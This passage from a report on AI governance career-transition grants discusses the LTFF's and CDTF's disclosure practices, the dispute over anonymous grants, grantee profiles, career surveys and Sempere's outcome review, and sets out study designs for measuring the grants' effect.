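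Neither total separates governance from technical safety or biosecurity, and neither includes the number of grants. $6.7 million would have helped about 336 people at $20,000 each, or 67 at $100,000 each. CDTF pays for both short internships and whole degrees, so either average is possible.

### What the lists leave out

The LTFF's lists contain only successful applicants. The fund turned down 666 applications in the second period, and nobody outside it knows how many were about governance. The acceptance rate for governance transition grants could be much higher or lower than the fund's 19.3%, so that figure is weak evidence about a policy applicant's chances.

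The stated purposes should also be read with care. Applicants usually wrote them, describing their plans in words meant to persuade a funder, and managers sometimes adjusted them later. For example, Bergal and colleagues describe a $71,000 policy grant outside AI, made to Solomon Sia for advice on how the United States regulates prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Their list of other grants includes $138,000 for Sia to "lobby" the regulator and legalise such markets. Anyone counting policy grants would have to decide whether this was one grant or two, and whether it paid for research or for lobbying.

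Some grants are missing from the records. In the first period, 52 grantees (16% of the total) asked for their grants not to be reported publicly. They received $1.41 million (12% of the money). In the second period, 13 grantees who received $529,819 made the same request, and another 25, who received $790,251, are listed in the report without their names.

Anonymous grants seem especially common in governance. Seven of the 11 grants in the table went to unnamed people, compared with about one in five of all the grants listed in the second report. People who hope to work in government have a reason to stay anonymous, since a future employer may search for their names.

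### The argument over anonymous grants

Donors and managers disagreed about how much of this secrecy was justified. After the first report came out, one manager suggested that some grantees did not want a small grant to tie them publicly to effective altruism or to worries about human extinction. The manager sympathised most with people early in their careers, who might still change direction. But the manager said that almost all grantees were close to the effective altruism community and influenced by it, and that most who asked for privacy only wanted to keep this connection from becoming widely known. That made the manager more uneasy about agreeing to their requests.

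One reader proposed tying disclosure to grant size, with generous privacy for small grants and junior researchers and more disclosure once someone received about $200,000 a year. Most of the anonymous grants were for $30,000 or less, but the larger ones accounted for much more of the money.

A manager also suggested letting donors restrict their gifts to public grants. The same reader objected that this would change nothing, because the fund could pay for the anonymous grants out of everyone else's donations. That is true only if few donors use the option. If 10% of spending is anonymous and donors restrict 80% of the money, all the anonymous grants have to come out of the remaining 20%, so half of every unrestricted dollar pays for grants the donor cannot see. The manager expected that few people would want to give on those terms.

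Secrecy is easiest to defend when publishing the work could be dangerous, as with some biosecurity research. Managers said such cases were a small minority of requests, and one did not want to use them as an excuse for the others. By 2024 Linchuan Zhang had moved slightly against anonymous grants. He suspected that some people asked for anonymity just because it can be annoying to have their funding source made public. He found this understandable in each case but bad for open discussion overall. Another manager disagreed.

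The Transformative AI Fund has a somewhat stricter policy. EA Funds leaves a grant out of the database when the fund and the grantee agree that the work should stay private, but still counts it in the published totals. That seems a sensible compromise for governance. The public gains little from knowing who took a $2,732 online course, but it has a stronger claim to know who funded someone who now advises a minister.

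### Funders' influence on policy staff

Journalists raised that question about a different kind of funding in 2023. In October, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from harms AI was already causing to speculative catastrophes, and that the resulting rules might suit the leading AI companies. Horizon and Open Philanthropy defended the programme as non-partisan and denied that the funder directed the fellows' work. Outside funding for congressional staff was not new, since scientific societies had sponsored fellows in Congress for decades.

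These were fellowships, not transition grants. Horizon chose the fellows, trained them, helped place them and supported them while they worked for public officials. With a transition grant, the employer chooses whom to hire and pays the salary, and the grant normally stops when the job begins, as it did for the person joining the Civil Service.

Part of the criticism still applies to transition grants. A funder can influence policy just by choosing people who already share its concerns, and the LTFF and CDTF both looked for interest in catastrophic risks when choosing whom to support. The assurance that nobody directs the fellows does not address this. But every scholarship with a mission selects people this way, and a funder has much less hold over someone whose rent it covers for a few months than over someone whose salary it pays.

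The LTFF grants most similar to the arrangement Politico described were probably two top-ups, of $15,000 and $9,675, for anonymous recipients who were already working at think tanks.

The fund's managers had noticed that attitudes toward effective altruism had changed. Zhang thought a link to the movement had been a mild advantage for Sia's regulatory work in 2022 but a moderate liability by 2023. Sia and his collaborator disagreed and still considered it an advantage.

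## What is known about results

No funder appears to have published how many people entered AI governance after receiving a transition grant. The evidence consists of a few success stories, surveys of people already in the field, one outsider's review of early LTFF grants, and some assurances from fund managers. Nearly all of it mixes governance with technical AI safety, biosecurity or community building.

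### Recipients the funder chose to profile

Coefficient Giving profiles four people who received CDTF grants, two of whom now work on governance. One is Cecil Abungu, who began his move from constitutional law with his first grant in early 2020. He spent six months at the Institute for Law and AI, then called the Legal Priorities Project, and six months with a team at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He read widely, watched lectures, presented at research seminars and got to know leading experts.

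He received his second grant in late 2021 and has combined his doctorate with work at ILINA, a programme that builds capacity for AI governance research and policy engagement in Africa. He hopes his research will lead policymakers to take AI risks more seriously, and that more Africans will start doing such research.

Abungu's record is excellent for someone new to the field, but he comments only on what would have happened without the second grant. He says he would probably have had to do other work to pay for the doctorate, which suggests that the grant freed up time. The profile has no information on what he would have done in 2020 without the first grant. Coefficient Giving also funds ILINA, so part of the evidence for the grant's success is work that the same funder supports.

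Robi Rahman entered AI governance less directly. While finishing a master's in data science, he used a CDTF grant for four months of part-time self-study and internships. He then spent two years as a data scientist at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, before joining the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Because his grant was for technical skills, anyone counting only governance grants would leave him out, and anyone checking after one year would have found him in a technical job.

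The funder chose these four cases, so they cannot show how often the grants work. CDTF's spending could have supported dozens or even hundreds of people, and either an excellent programme or a mediocre one could have produced four good outcomes among them.

They also include little about what the recipients would otherwise have done. Only Bryce Cai gives an estimate. He planned to use his grant to move into technical AI safety, but changed course when the biosecurity organisation SecureBio offered him an internship, and he now works there full-time. He thinks he would have made the move several months later without the grant.

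Julian Hazell, who wrote Open Philanthropy's list of governance talent profiles, gives a similar account of his own career. He told Bergal for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that a CDTF grant and a GovAI fellowship had made him useful much faster, but that he would probably have found his way into AI governance anyway. Hazell now works for Coefficient Giving and was endorsing this kind of funding, so his statement that he would probably have entered the field anyway is more credible than his praise for the funding.

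A grant that mostly helps someone start sooner is worth much less than a whole career. In an invented example, a $30,000 grant brings forward by six months a career that would have happened anyway, so the funder pays $60,000 per extra year of work. If the same grant instead raised someone's chance of a ten-year career in governance from 25% to 50%, it would add two and a half years on average, at $12,000 each. A funder that took credit for all ten years of a career it had only brought forward by six months would overstate its effect twentyfold. An earlier start may still be worth funding, especially for someone who expects the most important decisions about AI within a few years.

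### Surveys of people already in the field

In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy surveyed people about what had influenced their careers. According to Eli Rose, who worked on the 2020 survey, it had about a tenth as many respondents as that year's general survey of the effective altruism movement, but asked each of them far more. Open Philanthropy and its advisers invited people whose careers they judged valuable, and acknowledged that these judgements were quick and uncertain.

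In 2023, 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or were likely to, listed the four most important influences on their careers without prompting. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy's team was funding. They named university groups most often (25%), followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%).

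Transition grants barely feature in the published list of influences. Fourteen people (4%) named Open Philanthropy, which could mean a grant, a publication or a conversation with its staff. Neither CDTF nor the LTFF is listed separately, although the list includes influences that only five people named. Friends and ideas may do more than money to make people want a new career, or respondents may not have thought of a stipend as an influence, even if they could not have changed careers without it.

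Bergal warns that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence it was measuring, and that people may have named Open Philanthropy's grantees because Open Philanthropy was asking. The answers also mainly reflect events from 2020 to 2022.

Even a perfect survey of this kind could not give a success rate, because it samples people already in the field or close to it. If a fund supports 100 people and 10 end up in governance, a survey of governance staff might collect praise from all 10 and miss the other 90.

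Successful people also tend to have had several kinds of help. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, began safety research in 2022 with an LTFF grant. He told Bergal that his personal grants settled his worries about money and a stable career, and that having someone bet on him was motivating. But he also said that Apollo would not exist without the MATS programme, and he credited several people in the field and the donors who provided its starting capital. All of them may deserve credit, but if each funder counted Apollo as its own result, their combined total would count it several times.

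### A review that began with the grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Nuño Sempere, 2021) avoided this problem by starting with everyone the LTFF had funded in its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere briefly searched Google and two online forums for each one, followed up on some, and judged how well each project had gone compared with expectations.

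| Sempere's rating | Money | Share of money | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | $178,500 | 22% | 6 | 26% |
| Met expectations | $147,250 | 18% | 5 | 22% |
| Fell short of hopes | $80,000 | 10% | 3 | 13% |
| Failed | $110,000 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Too little found to judge | $287,900 | 36% | 6 | 26% |
| All rated grants | $803,650 | 100% | 23 | 100% |

Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%, but in his table 11 of the 23 grants (48%), which received about 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. Excluding the six grants on which he found very little information, the rate is 11 of 17, or 65%.

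The true rate could lie well outside that range. If all 11 unknown grants failed, the success rate for the 28 would be 39%, and if they all succeeded it would be 79%. These figures exclude five more grants, worth $195,000, which Sempere left out because of perceived conflicts of interest. He was at first inclined to count a grant as a failure if he could find no results, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. This problem would be worse in policy, where a grantee's best work may be a confidential memo to a minister.

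His ratings also measure success against expectations rather than how much good a project did. He rated a $39,000 grant for Robert Miles's AI safety videos as more successful than expected because average views had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. He added that the videos' value probably depended on whether they produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he could not measure.

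Sempere found that people with experience doing the work they proposed seemed to do significantly better, though he gave no figures. He suggested a model in which people first do the work for free, show that they can do it, and then get paid. His finding supports the weight funders give to track records, and is discouraging for newcomers to policy. But experienced people are also more likely to succeed without a grant, so a funder that backed only them could have a high success rate even if its grants made little difference.

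Hardly any of these grants concerned policy careers. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) includes one that did, but it paid the organisers of a two-day workshop in Europe for people interested in AI governance, not someone changing careers. Two other grants supported research on AI strategy, and the round's upskilling grant, $10,000 to Orpheus Lummis, was for technical study. The smaller round, in EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), funded projects such as a summer school and MIRI's research, and included nothing for policy careers.

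Sempere published only two of his individual assessments, so nobody outside the fund can check how the workshop turned out. He showed the rest to some LTFF managers but withheld them from the public because a bad review might hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and because some of his judgements could be wrong. Any funder that publishes results for individuals will face the same problem, though it could publish totals, as he did.

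### The evaluation the LTFF planned

In 2023 a reader asked the LTFF what fraction of its upskilling grantees were doing valuable work in their subject several years later. A manager replied that the fund had published nothing on this but was evaluating past grants, especially those for upskilling. Lightweight internal checks suggested that these grants were often useful for "accelerating people", including into fields other than the one they had studied. The manager hoped to have data to share within a few months and wanted to involve outside groups to reduce bias.

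The manager also said that long-term results were scarce because the fund had been making such grants for only a year or two. When the reader pointed to the 2019 grant to Lummis, the manager accepted the correction, explained that the fund had only recently made such grants in large numbers, and promised to pass the early cases to the evaluation team.

The fund does not appear to have published the evaluation before it closed in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF*, the departing manager did not mention the evaluation and described the fund's track record as mostly reflecting "particular people's judgement". If that is right, even good results would be only weak evidence of how well its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will do, because it has a different team.

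The favourable internal checks deserve little weight. The managers were judging their own decisions, gave no numbers, and counted useful work in any field as a good result, so someone who studied governance and then became a good technical researcher counted as a success. That standard is reasonable for a fund concerned with all catastrophic risks, but it doesn't help in judging how often a grant leads to a policy job.

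### Outside checks on the funders

In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), Giving What We Can recommended the LTFF to donors because the fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and room to spend more. It also thought the fund should respond faster and record more and better reasoning for its grants. Each evaluation took about 10 researcher-days, including planning and correspondence. The evaluators were judging whether donors should rely on the fund, and did not report how its grantees' careers turned out.

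*Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) gives two reasons for not relying on results. Work on global catastrophic risks offers few direct signs of which projects had which effects, and experts often disagree about whether a grant was good or bad. Townsend thought a donation to the LTFF was more likely than one to the Emerging Challenges Fund to pay for something that would otherwise go unfunded. That comparison only concerns funding, though, and a project with no other funder may still go ahead because the applicant has savings.

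Giving What We Can does not think its 2023 conclusion carries over to the Transformative AI Fund. It approached eight possible evaluators of catastrophic-risk work in 2026 but found only one available and ready, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027. The Transformative AI Fund will be only months old by then, which is too early to know whether a law student it supported entered government.

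BlueDot is better placed to report results soon, because it already collects final reports on its Career Transition Grants and may ask recipients for a follow-up later. So far it has published the number and value of its awards, but apparently no figures on what recipients did next. BlueDot said in an early announcement, *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants*, that a programme of 77 small grants had "worked" and would expand. Most of those grants paid for computing, typically a few hundred dollars' worth, and most recipients worked on technical safety, so the claim has little bearing on policy careers.

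In *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP*, Coefficient Giving expected about $5,500 of social benefit per dollar from most of the money it was awarding in that round to organisations that help people change careers, but called the numbers early and uncertain. The estimate covers organisations in many fields, and Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published an equivalent for CDTF. It also found that applicants monitored their outcomes in widely different ways, and was considering clearer standards.

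### What a comparison group can change

None of this evidence compares grantees with similar people who got no grant. An American job-training trial shows why such a comparison matters. It tested the Department of Labor's TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative programmes, which trained unemployed and underemployed people for jobs in fields such as computing, manufacturing and healthcare.

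In the Department of Labor's *Evaluation of Strategies Used in the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative*, participants seemed to make progress. Their employment rate rose from 64% before they entered the programs to 69% two years later, and 59% earned more in their second year after entry than in the year before it.

For five of the 53 programmes, researchers also ran a randomised trial, in which 952 people were randomly assigned to have access to the services or not. Vermette, Schaberg and Gasper (2025), in *Three-Year Impacts of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs*, found no effect on employment or earnings. In the third year, about 76% of the programme group and 80% of the control group worked at some point, and both groups earned around $22,000 on average. The four-point gap could easily have arisen by chance, so it is not evidence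 of harm. But because people without access to the programmes did about as well, the gains among participants were a poor guide to the training's effect.

The result does not suggest that governance grants fail, because those programmes offered training to people who faced barriers to getting it, whereas transition grants give money and time to applicants whom funders chose for their promise. The result is relevant only to how to evaluate the grants, since people who seek career help are often about to improve their situation anyway.

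### Applicants just above and below the bar

A funder could learn much of this without a randomised trial by comparing applicants who scored just above its funding threshold with those who scored just below it. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. If assessors score applications out of 10 and the funder accepts everything above 6, applicants who scored 6.1 and 5.9 are probably almost equally promising, since two assessors could easily differ by more than 0.2 points. If far more of the funded group work in governance three years later, the grants are the most likely explanation.

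The LTFF's grantmaking could have supported such a study. The fund rated applications numerically and moved its funding threshold several times as its finances changed, so similar applicants could be accepted in one month and rejected in another. Researchers could have looked up both groups' later jobs, mostly from public profiles, and reported the results without naming anyone.

The comparison would still have weaknesses. Some rejected applicants would have found money elsewhere, which would make the grants look less useful than they were. Rejected applicants also have little reason to answer questions from a fund that turned them down. And the results would apply only to borderline applicants. The best applicants might gain more from a grant, or less because they have other options.

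A funder that cannot afford to support all the applicants near its cutoff could also choose among them by lottery. It would sometimes reject someone its assessors slightly preferred, but such slight preferences predict performance poorly, so the loss would be small.

The main obstacle to measuring the effect of governance grants alone is small sample size. If 50% of borderline applicants would enter the field without a grant and 70% would with one, a simple comparison would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The LTFF's published lists for January 2022 to March 2024 contain only 11 clear governance transition grants, and many of the recipients were probably not borderline applicants. Funders would have to pool several years of applications, or include technical safety and accept that an average across both fields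 might hide a different result for policy.
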